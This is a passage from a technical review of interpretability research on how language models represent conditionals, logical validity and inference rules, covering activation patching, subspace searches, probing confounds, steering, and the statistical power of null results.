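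How general this mechanism is depends on the task. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in Llama-3.1-70B when it completed letter strings ("i j k" becomes "i j l", so "w x y" becomes "w x z") and verbal analogies with synonyms or antonyms. For ABA and ABB, the scores of symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.54, so the two patterns used many of the same heads. For synonyms and antonyms the correlation was −0.63, so heads important for one tended to be unimportant for the other. In Davies's terms, the simple patterns have a common cause, but the word relations mostly share a common layout. In the letter strings, MLPs after the retrieval heads seem to turn the retrieved letter into its neighbour, which a pointer alone cannot do.

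A later paper concerns how a network can keep words and roles apart in the first place. If a vector for "if P then Q" were only the sum of a vector for P and one for Q, it would be identical to the vector for "if Q then P". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks solve this with tensor products, an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each word has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Let P be (1, 0) and Q be (0, 1), and let the roles "condition" and "consequent" also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

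$$\text{if P then Q} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{if Q then P} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a real network, McCoy and colleagues fit an approximation of the form

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

to its internal vectors, then substitute the approximation for the originals and see whether the network still behaves the same. It largely did in seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, which they tested on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit a role. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The approximation even worked for words in roles where it had never seen them during fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject, which a list of memorised combinations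 could not do.

This helps explain how a stated rule could survive a change of words, because the content of P can change while its role as the condition stays the same. But this is evidence about how networks represent premises, and a network could represent "if P then Q" perfectly and still have no general way of drawing the conclusion.

### Four prompts for one conditional

Thavarasa and Sukumar studied a task closer to modus ponens because the prompt states a conditional. The prompt begins with the rule about dogs and cats, gives eight solved examples such as "Number: 6 Output: dog", and ends with a new number. The model has to check whether the condition holds and then choose a word.

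To learn which of these a layer has done, they compare four prompts. The base prompt has the standard rule and a number above 5, such as 7, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". They copy the residual stream at the last token of each of the other three prompts, the donors, into the base run, one layer at a time. The table shows what the base run should then answer, depending on what the layer holds. "Pairing" means which word goes with a true condition.

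| Donor | Condition | Donor's answer | If the layer holds the condition | If it holds the answer word | If it holds only the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, 3 | false | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| Reversed rule, 7 | true | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, 3 | false | dog | cat | dog | cat |

In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, layers 20 to 22 behaved as if they held the condition. The donor with the reversed rule and a 7 never changed the answer, while the donor with the reversed rule and a 3 changed it in 97 to 100 percent of cases. At layer 23, the donor with a 7 changed the answer in 99 percent of cases and the donor with a 3 in 0 percent, as expected if that layer holds the answer word. None of these layers showed the pattern expected for pairing alone.

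Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and translated the prompts into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping "dog" and "cat" in English. That makes 18 combinations of model and language. They had decided beforehand to test each combination at the layer where the standard rule with a false condition had the largest effect. They would count the condition as isolated if, at that layer, the reversed rule changed at most 20 percent of answers when its condition was true and at least 60 percent when it was false. Seventeen combinations passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed because it reached only 57 percent on the second measure, but it passed a few layers earlier, so the problem was probably the choice of layer.

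The result also held in Gemma-3-4B for other conditions, including whether a number is 2, 3, 5 or 7 and whether a letter is a vowel. It held for other output words, such as "block" and "allow" or "snow leopard" and "tree frog", and for a version with three possible outputs. So the model computes the condition in much the same layers whatever the words are.

This evidence has two gaps. The donor and the base in the reported swaps always have the same two output words, so the swaps don't show that a "true" from a dog-and-cat prompt would work in a fox-and-owl prompt. The layer might also hold the number instead of the truth value, since 3 and 7 differ in both. Thavarasa and Sukumar point out that the number's own position stops affecting the answer by layer 20, but by then the model could have copied the number to the last token. They suggest settling this by patching between rules with different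 thresholds. For example, 4 makes "greater than 3" true but "greater than 5" false. If the state from a "greater than 3" prompt with the number 4 were patched into a "greater than 5" prompt, the answer "dog" would mean the model was using the truth value, and "cat" would mean it was using the number.

Even a clear truth value would be an input to modus ponens, not the rule itself. (When the condition is false, "otherwise" gives a second conditional, and "cat" follows from that.) If the model has a general way of applying such rules, it should be in whatever connects the condition to the answer, which Thavarasa and Sukumar call the router.

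### A router that knows only two words

The table can't rule out a router at layer 23. A layer that held both the condition and the pairing would behave just like one that held the finished answer, because the patch would copy both the condition and the pairing. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore used distributed alignment search to look for a smaller part of the vector that holds the pairing. A general router might represent whether the first or second word goes with true. Swapping that state should then change "fox" to "owl" as reliably as it changes "dog" to "cat".

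They searched at the first layer where patches followed the answer word, in subspaces with 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions. In every model and at every size, the subspace swapped "dog" and "cat" in all 32 test items but worked on "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3 percent of cases. If they had tested only new numbers, they would have reported a perfect router in each model.

The likely reason is that the search found the difference between two words. If the subspace holds only what distinguishes "dog" from "cat", a "fox" prompt and an "owl" prompt hardly differ within it, so swapping that part of their activations has almost no effect. In the Gemma models, the subspace overlapped somewhat with the direction that separates the two answers (cosines of 0.15 to 0.39, where 1 means the same direction). In Qwen3-8B the overlap was at most 0.09, so it is less clear what the search found there.

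A test across languages supports this explanation. In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace fitted on English prompts worked in 97 to 100 percent of cases when the rule and examples were in Tamil, and in 99 percent when they were in Chinese, with "dog" and "cat" still the output words. The subspace therefore depends on the output words and hardly at all on the language of the rule.

One objection is that a search with a single pair of words does not favor a general router, since a direction specific to "dog" and "cat" fits the training data equally well. Thavarasa and Sukumar tried to address this by fitting one subspace in Gemma-3-4B to two pairs at once, dog/cat and block/allow. A single dimension was enough to score 100 percent on both, but the subspace still worked on fox/owl in less than 1 percent of cases. On flag/approve, it worked in 0, 46, 7 and 32 percent of cases with 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions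 respectively. This partial and erratic success probably comes from the similarity of the words, since "flag" is close in meaning to "block" and "approve" to "allow". The control makes a general router at this site less likely, but two pairs with 24 training items each may not be enough to make a word-specific solution harder to find than a general one.

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for routing heads. In each model, they ranked late heads twice by how much of the change in answer each head carried, first from a prompt with the reversed rule and then from one with the standard rule and a different number. The two rankings were nearly the same, and they conclude that there are no separate routing heads. This comparison is weak because the answer is "cat" for both donor prompts. Heads that write the finished answer would rank highest in both lists and could hide heads that matter only when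 the rule changes.

The subspace search is better evidence, but it covered only the last token, linear subspaces of up to eight dimensions, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each experiment was run once, and the control with two pairs used one model. The pairing could well be elsewhere, such as at the words of the rule or in the solved examples, where later heads could retrieve it.

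On this reading, the two verdicts are closer than they sound. In Llama-3.1-70B, too, the state at the last position is fairly abstract in the middle layers and resembles particular words in the late layers. Yang and colleagues consider the last stage symbolic because of how the retrieval heads find the word, even though the heads output the word itself. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for an abstract state at about the point where, in Yang's account, the retrieval heads have already used the pointer to find the word.

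### Copying the word from an example

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a mechanism that could choose between any two words without an abstract router at the last token. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and two other models of similar size.

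In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. The class affects these heads' keys and the label affects their values. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, patching only the values at the labels in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B produced 86 percent of the resulting change. When they replaced one sentence with one of the other class, patching only the keys in those layers produced about 82 percent.

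This process doesn't need a state for "the first word goes with true". The last token holds the class of the new sentence until the heads find a match, and then it holds a word. Thavarasa and Sukumar found the same order in their models, with the condition before the answer. Since their prompts contain eight solved examples, those models could be treating "greater than 5" as a class and copying the word from examples that share it, perhaps without using the stated rule. This is a conjecture, because Gao and Gao studied other models and a task with no stated rule. If it is right, the router is a mechanism that works for many words, and a search for a subspace at the last token would miss it.

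The same heads handled symbols like "foo" and rare words like "zorp", but the mechanism may not be fully independent of words. Gao and Gao also tested ordinary class names, such as "animal" and "food", as labels. By comparing prompts with correct labels to prompts with the labels swapped, they separated the model's preference into a part that followed the examples and a part that followed the words' meanings. The two parts were about equally large. When they left only the heads identified on arbitrary labels running, between a quarter and a half of the part that followed the examples remained. Much of the rest came from additional heads, many of which also attend to matching labels but hardly matter when the labels are meaningless. The words' meanings affected the answer mostly through the MLPs, outside this circuit.

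## Reading logical validity from hidden states

Researchers have trained probes to detect simple properties, such as whether a number is greater than 5, and also properties of whole arguments. In 2023, for example, Yifan Hou and colleagues used the attention patterns of language models to recover proof trees, which show the statements that support each conclusion. Most later studies probe the residual stream instead, usually to detect whether an argument is valid.

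### Valid arguments and true conclusions

The argument "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines" is valid and has a true conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is also valid, but its conclusion is false. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi tested how well ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families classify such syllogisms as valid or invalid. Qwen2.5-32B correctly labeled all the valid syllogisms with true conclusions, but only 61 percent of those with false ones. For invalid syllogisms, it was correct 98 percent of the time when the conclusion was false and 68 percent when it was true. The average of these two gaps in accuracy, 0.348, is the model's content effect. A value of 0 would mean that the conclusion's truth had no influence, and 1 that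 it decided every answer.

To see how the model represents validity, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token before the answer and computed

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average vector for the syllogisms that the model itself called valid or invalid. They then added this vector when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In the late layers this reversed nearly every answer, while in the early layers it did almost nothing.

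The plausibility vector comes from the same calculation, applied to single statements that the model judged true or false. In the late layers of the two main models, its cosine with the validity vector was roughly 0.5 to 0.64. The validity vector's cosines with vectors for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request is harmful, were between −0.17 and 0.13. The plausibility vector also reversed judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this worked for more than 75 percent of answers in at least one layer.

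These directions can be read from the hidden states, and changing them changes the answer, but what they represent is less certain. At the position just before the answer, the model prepares to write "valid" or "true". These words are close in meaning, which might partly explain why the vectors resemble each other. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own probe, which learned to distinguish correct from incorrect answers about entailment and contradiction. The models got most entailments right and almost all contradictions wrong, so the probe may have detected which answer the model was about to give rather than whether it was correct.

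The similarity of the two vectors helps predict the content effect. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in their cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). But similarity can't fully explain the effect, because a chain of thought greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the cosine.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms.

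| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Answer only | 81.6% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Answer only, vector added | 82.2% | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chain of thought | 94.6% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer only | 86.5% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer only, vector added | 96.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chain of thought | 96.7% | 0.014 |

The two figures of 96.7 may be a copying error, since another table in the paper gives 98.5 percent for Qwen3-14B with a chain of thought. The researchers also chose the layer for its higher accuracy and lower content effect, so part of the improvement may come from that choice. Even so, the content effect falls by a large amount in both models.

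It's less clear that the vector works by separating validity from plausibility, as the paper proposes. The same vector is added to every prompt, so it could just make the model more likely to answer "valid". Qwen3-14B's errors were mostly on valid syllogisms with false conclusions, so answering "valid" more often would raise its accuracy and lower its content effect.

### When the dataset gives away the answer

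A probe can also succeed because the property it is meant to detect goes together with something else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple demonstration. Let $T$ be 1 if the target property is present and 0 if not, let $N$ be the same for some nuisance property, and compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \tfrac{1}{2}N.$$

If $T$ is validity and $N$ is plausibility, $s_2$ is 1 or 1.5 for valid arguments and 0 or 0.5 for invalid ones. Both scores therefore separate valid from invalid arguments perfectly, although $s_2$ also depends on plausibility.

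Klein found that probes for a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service can also respond to the reviewer's opinion of the food. In the training data, the two opinions agreed 90 percent of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, Klein looked at the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Changing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between good and bad service. When the training data had no such correlation, the scores of the most accurate probes moved by only 2 to 28 percent of that distance.

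*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions for each of three types of reasoning. Each type came from a different dataset, so reasoning type and dataset were completely correlated. Deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems. Inductive questions, which call for generalising from observations, came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, came from αNLI. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

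Since each type came from a single dataset, the probe could have recognised the dataset from its vocabulary or layout. Sahoo and colleagues therefore used regression to predict the hidden states from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that the format of the tasks accounted for the entire separation between the types.

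But the probe was bound to fail, because each type of reasoning came from its own dataset. Suppose Qwen3-14B had a unit that was active only during deduction. Its value would be 1 on LogiQA questions and 0 on the rest, so the regression would predict it perfectly from the dataset and subtract all of it.

The same goes for anything a linear probe could use. Ordinary regression on the dataset leaves residuals $r_i$ whose average is zero within each dataset. If class $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ questions, a logistic probe that starts with zero weights and predicts each class at its overall frequency has a gradient proportional to

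$$\sum_i \left(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - \tfrac{n_k}{n}\right) r_i = n_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r) = 0,$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average residual in class $k$ and $\bar r$ the average over all questions. The probe's loss has no local minima other than the global one, so a zero gradient means that no other weights do better. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions slightly, but the effect is nearly the same.)

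The experiment therefore can't show whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction separately. Restricting the comparison to the two datasets with four answer options doesn't help, because each still has its own type of reasoning. Klein's results suggest that the remedy is to break the correlation before training the probe, for example by writing deductive and inductive questions about the same subjects in the same format.

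Sahoo and colleagues also ran a steering test, which the regression does not affect. They pushed the activations from the average of one type towards the average of another and compared the result with pushes of equal size in 20 random directions. On a measure of recovered accuracy, the chosen direction scored 40.0 percent and the random ones 31.7 percent on average, with p = 0.286. They computed the p-value as

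$$p = \frac{k+1}{20+1},$$

where $k$ is the number of random directions that did at least as well, so five of the 20 did. With so few comparisons, the chosen direction had to beat every random one to reach the usual 5 percent level. The test gives no sign that this direction controls reasoning, but the direction runs from one dataset to another and may consist mostly of differences in format. A direction for deduction, if there is one, could still have an effect.

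### A verdict from a model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoided the dataset problem by using valid and invalid versions of the same arguments. They took 30 proof structures, wrote each one about 20 different subjects, and asked models whether a candidate conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were correct, and the other half each differed from a correct one by a single change, such as a negation or swapping "module" and "application".

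Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions. Yet a linear probe on its layer 18 activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, on proof structures that it had not seen in training. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Some of this success did not come from inference. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the candidate conclusion alone, without the premises, the AUC was still 0.817. Negated conclusions were especially easy to recognise this way, probably because many of them sound odd. The best evidence of inference comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, which kept the words the same and the sentence grammatical. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. Only 46 of the invalid conclusions were of this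 type, but for them the model must have related the conclusion to the premises.

Validity could also be read from the model's output without a probe. The logit difference between "YES" and "NO", which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, had an AUC of 0.887. It was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was positive in every case, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Counting an answer as "YES" only when the margin exceeded about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, again on proof structures not used to set the threshold. Putting four solved examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81 percent. It brought the average margin to almost exactly zero but changed the order of the margins much less.

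In larger models the probe had hardly any advantage left. Its AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.010 for Qwen3-4B and 0.008 for Qwen3-8B. However, a probe still gave the right verdict on 63 percent of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

A test by Villuri and colleagues also helps address the doubt about answer words in the syllogism experiments. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. A score so far below 0.5 means the model distinguished valid from invalid almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong letters. At least in this model, judging validity and choosing the answer word are therefore separate steps. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar order in their work, where the model determined whether the condition was true before choosing between "dog" and "cat".

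Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reach a similar view using knowledge questions. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. For each model, they used 50 labelled questions to compute a direction, the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. On three benchmarks, this direction was always worse at identifying correct answers than the best method that used the model's output, by 3.4 to 26 points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a popular misconception, the direction did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction computed from the answers without their questions kept 96 percent of the accuracy, so most of the advantage probably came from detecting whether the answer text itself was true. This resembles the probe that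 judged conclusions without their premises.

### Properties that a probe can read but steering does not change

The validity vector in the syllogism experiments could be read from the model's activations and also affected its answers. Often, a direction that probes can read has no such effect. In *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), probes read a target property from Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. The tasks were contrasts between answer formats rather than logic problems. Probe AUC was at least 0.99 for every model size from the first checkpoint, at 1,000 training steps. Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's learned direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, this had no more effect on the answer than a random push. In four it moved the answer the wrong way, and in one it helped.

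Even those five exceptions are weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce about two. The experiment could also have missed small effects in the two largest models, where the measurement noise was about 0.03, twice the largest effect Xun found anywhere. However, when Xun tried stronger pushes, the response stayed flat.

The best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the network varies it. Suppose one unit holds a signal plus noise, and a second unit holds only the same noise. A probe recovers the signal by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$, but the signal changes only the first unit. Pushing along $(1, -1)$ raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount, so the input to a later component that adds the two does not change. The vectors for validity and plausibility were differences between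 averages, which avoids this problem. They also kept their natural length, whereas Xun's basic push had a length of 1 regardless of model size. These choices may account for as much of the contrast between the two studies as the properties they examined.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the same question on a task where the right procedure is known. They trained networks with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets in the right order. In "([{}])", the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Probes could partly read the depth, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Removing the directions for distance between brackets had almost no effect. When they instead blocked the attention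 link from a closing bracket to the bracket it had to match, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

Further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the attention head uses the directions from which depth can be read to find the matching bracket, even though a network can look up a particular bracket without counting depth. Removing these directions from the residual stream shows only that the network can do without them there, so it doesn't establish that they are unused.

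### A subspace for judging conditionals

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked how little of the residual stream a model needs to judge an argument. Each of their prompts has a rule of the form "if A then B", a second premise and a conclusion. The prompts come closer to testing for modus ponens than the syllogisms do, because they include the two classic fallacies.

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
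|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | A | B | yes |
| Denying the antecedent | not A | not B | no |
| Affirming the consequent | B | A | no |
| Modus tollens | not B | not A | yes |

The model answers 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. To find the smallest subspace that will do, the researchers replaced the activation $h$ at every token with

$$\mu + UU^{\top}(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of $U$ span the subspace. This keeps whatever lies in the subspace and removes everything else. They trained $U$ so that the model's answers changed as little as possible, then tried smaller and smaller subspaces.

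Two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B were enough to keep accuracy close to that of the intact model, as was one dimension at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. This held for both subspaces even with meaningless words and sentence patterns not used in the training. Removing only the subspace reduced accuracy on the logic task to about chance but largely spared general knowledge, working memory and multiplication. The general knowledge questions also had 1 and 2 as answers, so their largely intact accuracy indicates that the subspace does more than carry the choice between two digits.

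The damage caused by removing Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace is good evidence that the intact model relies on it. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a search can find a subspace that works only through a normally dormant pathway. But Kean and Boix-Adsera optimised theirs to preserve the answers when everything else was removed, not to cause damage when it was missing.

Linear probes on the same prompts could read validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. This is more informative than usual, because a linear probe can't compute validity here from the two facts that determine it. Let $x$ be 1 if the second premise is about A and 0 if it is about B, and let $y$ be 1 if it affirms that statement and 0 if it denies it. The valid forms are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so a linear score that is positive only for valid arguments would need

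$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0, \quad b > 0, \quad w_1 + b < 0, \quad w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, so no such score exists. A probe could compute "both premises are present" by itself, but it can read validity only from a vector in which the network has already combined $x$ and $y$.

### A verdict is not a rule

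These experiments provide good evidence that some models represent whether an argument is valid and use that representation when they answer. A representation of validity is not yet an inference rule of either kind, because its value depends on the argument the model is reading, while a rule such as modus ponens is the same whatever the argument. It also doesn't identify which rule makes an argument valid, since it has the same value for modus ponens, modus tollens and a valid syllogism.

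Adding the validity vector makes the model call an argument valid, including one that affirms the consequent, but this gives no reason to think that the model would now use that fallacy to draw conclusions. Similarly, changing a calculator's display from 5 to 6 changes the answer shown but not how the calculator adds. An explicit rule would have to be used in drawing conclusions, so changing it should change the inferences themselves. Bertolazzi's models and Kean's also received the conclusion in the prompt, so they never had to draw it.

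The verdict can also be wrong, which is necessary for it to count as a representation. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe on GPT-OSS-20B that was trained on cases the model had judged correctly and distinguished valid from invalid solutions with about 89 percent accuracy. The same probe did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model judged valid. As the model wrote out its assessment of these, the probe's estimate that they were valid rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8. The direction seems to follow the model's conclusion about an argument, even when that conclusion is wrong.

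A verdict may come from a tacit rule, from a check of every truth assignment like the one in Palumbo's network, or from the plausibility of the conclusion. Kean and Boix-Adsera's results make plausibility an unlikely source for their prompts, since the models could also judge arguments made of meaningless words. The results also narrow down where to look for the mechanism. A subspace with one or two dimensions is too small to represent the premises, so at the layers where it is enough, the model has already mostly worked out how the premises relate. Earlier layers needed larger subspaces. If those models apply modus ponens when they judge an argument, they probably do so in these earlier layers, before the verdict becomes easy to read.

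## What a negative result establishes

If someone searches those earlier layers for modus ponens and finds nothing, the model may not have the rule, or the search may have missed it. Several searches for rules have found nothing, and the conclusions one could draw from them range from a claim about one layer to a claim about the whole model.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one above it.

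| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No linear probe can read the rule at the tested site | Probes that fail there but succeed on something known to be present |
| The model does not use the rule at that site | Interventions on everything there that could carry the rule, with no effect on the inferences |
| No part that applies the rule works with new words | Transfer tests at every plausible site, with a search that would have found a general part |
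| No single mechanism carries out all inferences of this form | A nearly complete account of how the model makes them, showing separate causes |
| The model does not follow the rule | Failures on new kinds of problem that have no other explanation |

The stronger claims don't always imply the weaker ones, or the reverse. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's prompts, for example, an argument is valid if two facts about it agree. A linear probe for validity fails on a layer that holds both facts without combining them, but the next layer can still combine them. The network that Palumbo and colleagues trained to test every truth assignment has no mechanism for modus ponens, yet its method never contradicts the rule.

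Even the weakest claim depends on how the researchers trained the probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong solutions to mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models. In some solutions, a single step had made recovery impossible, while in others the model could still have reached the right answer. One probe on the 8B model usually gave the unrecoverable solutions a higher score for correctness than the recoverable ones (AUC 0.76). Another probe, trained differently on the same layers, usually gave them a lower score (0.40). The researchers also tried to locate the step that made recovery impossible, but no single probe did this better than a rule based only on the solution's length. They limit this negative result to the probe designs, training labels, layers and data they used.

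The claim that no single mechanism exists is much harder to support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. Finding one circuit for modus ponens with letters and another for modus ponens with everyday words would therefore not rule out a shared mechanism, which might be among the components outside both circuits.

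An internal search alone cannot settle whether a model follows a rule, because that is a question about the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests have to include new kinds of problem, such as reversed conditionals, longer proofs, invented words and unfamiliar layouts, because a model that uses a shortcut can pass the familiar tests without the rule. A model that has the rule can also fail a test for an unrelated reason. Qwen3-0.6B, for instance, answered "YES" to every question about validity, although its scores for "YES" were higher when the argument was valid.

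### What a null does to the odds

How much a null should change someone's mind depends on the method's power, the probability that it finds the rule if the rule is there. Let $p$ be the probability that someone gave to the rule before the search, and $\alpha$ the rate at which the method reports a rule that doesn't exist. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1-\text{power})}{p\,(1-\text{power}) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

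Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models have the rule, and that a search has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With a power of 0.3, the search misses the rule in 350 of the 500 models that have it and correctly finds nothing in 475 of the others. So 350 of the 825 negative results are wrong, and a negative result lowers the probability that a model has the rule only from 0.5 to 0.42. With a power of 0.9, only 50 of 525 negative results are wrong, and the probability falls to 0.10. If the method can't detect the rule at all, it still reports one 5 percent of the time, whether or not the model has it, so a negative result leaves the probability at 0.5.

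Repeating a weak search adds evidence slowly. Matching the evidence from one null result with a power of 0.9 would take eight independent null results with a power of 0.3, and searches that use the same method are hardly independent because they miss the same things. The conclusion also depends on the prior probability. Someone who initially gives a tacit rule a probability of 0.9, perhaps because the model deduces so well, would still give it about 0.49 after a null result from the stronger search.

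A method that rarely gives false alarms can still miss real signals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes a test that never reported a signal in pure noise. When the researchers added a small real signal, the test missed it in all 20 cases in each of two settings. Another test on the same problems detected the signal in 11 of 20 cases in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with at most one false alarm.

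A null result can also be uninformative when the positive controls, cases in which the effect is known to exist, have passed. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological responses, the controls passed and the result for each individual was null. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect, and they warn that such a null can be "a negative result about nothing at all". The controls showed only that the measurement worked for the effects used as controls.

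### Finding a rule that someone put there

Researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know to measure power directly. One way to get them is to write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compile it into weights with Tracr. The compiled weights look quite unlike those produced by ordinary training. InterpBench is therefore a collection of new test networks trained to carry out the same computations with more natural weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench with a benchmark of 84 circuits and 163 labelled components.

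Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used such models to test methods that search for circuits. These methods estimate whether each connection in the network belongs to the circuit. On 16 held-out cases, the version they selected had a median AUC of 0.946, but in a quarter of the cases the AUC was about 0.84 or less. The AUC doesn't give a method's power, which depends on how high a score the researcher requires to count a connection as part of the circuit.

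These figures are probably too optimistic for pretrained models. InterpBench's networks are trained with a penalty on any contribution from components outside the intended circuit, which removes many of the backups and side routes that complicate a search in an ordinary model. Tan and colleagues also know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can check the method's score on one.

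An experimenter can also plant a rule through the training data. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses conditionals such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The experimenter copies one layer's attention output from a prompt about Bob into a prompt about Alice, and checks whether "builder" becomes more likely. A method that missed such a rule would have little power, but finding it would show only that the method can detect a particular conditional. The two-layer network that Maltoni and Ferrara trained is a better positive control for modus ponens, because one of its heads produces the conclusion whatever the letters are. But the network has only two heads, and a method that works on it may fail on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. Training a large model to obey a new rule would not solve this, because the experimenter still would not know how the model does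 it.

Results on constructed and natural cases can differ greatly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a program that looks for simpler descriptions of physical systems. In 24 systems built to have such a description, the acceptance test passed the correct one every time when the researchers supplied it, but only 17 times when the program had to find it. On a public collection of chaotic systems, the program found no useful description that passed. Those systems may have no linear description of the kind the program looks for, or the program may be worse at finding such descriptions there than in the constructed systems. Its success rate on the constructed systems doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

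### Rules that a decoder cannot read

The simplest way to miss a rule is to test the wrong part of the model. For example, Chauhan and colleagues altered the vector for a word in a conditional. This often changed GPT-2's answers when they did it in the first layer, but rarely by layer 6. Someone who tested only the later layers would have concluded that the model ignores the rule.

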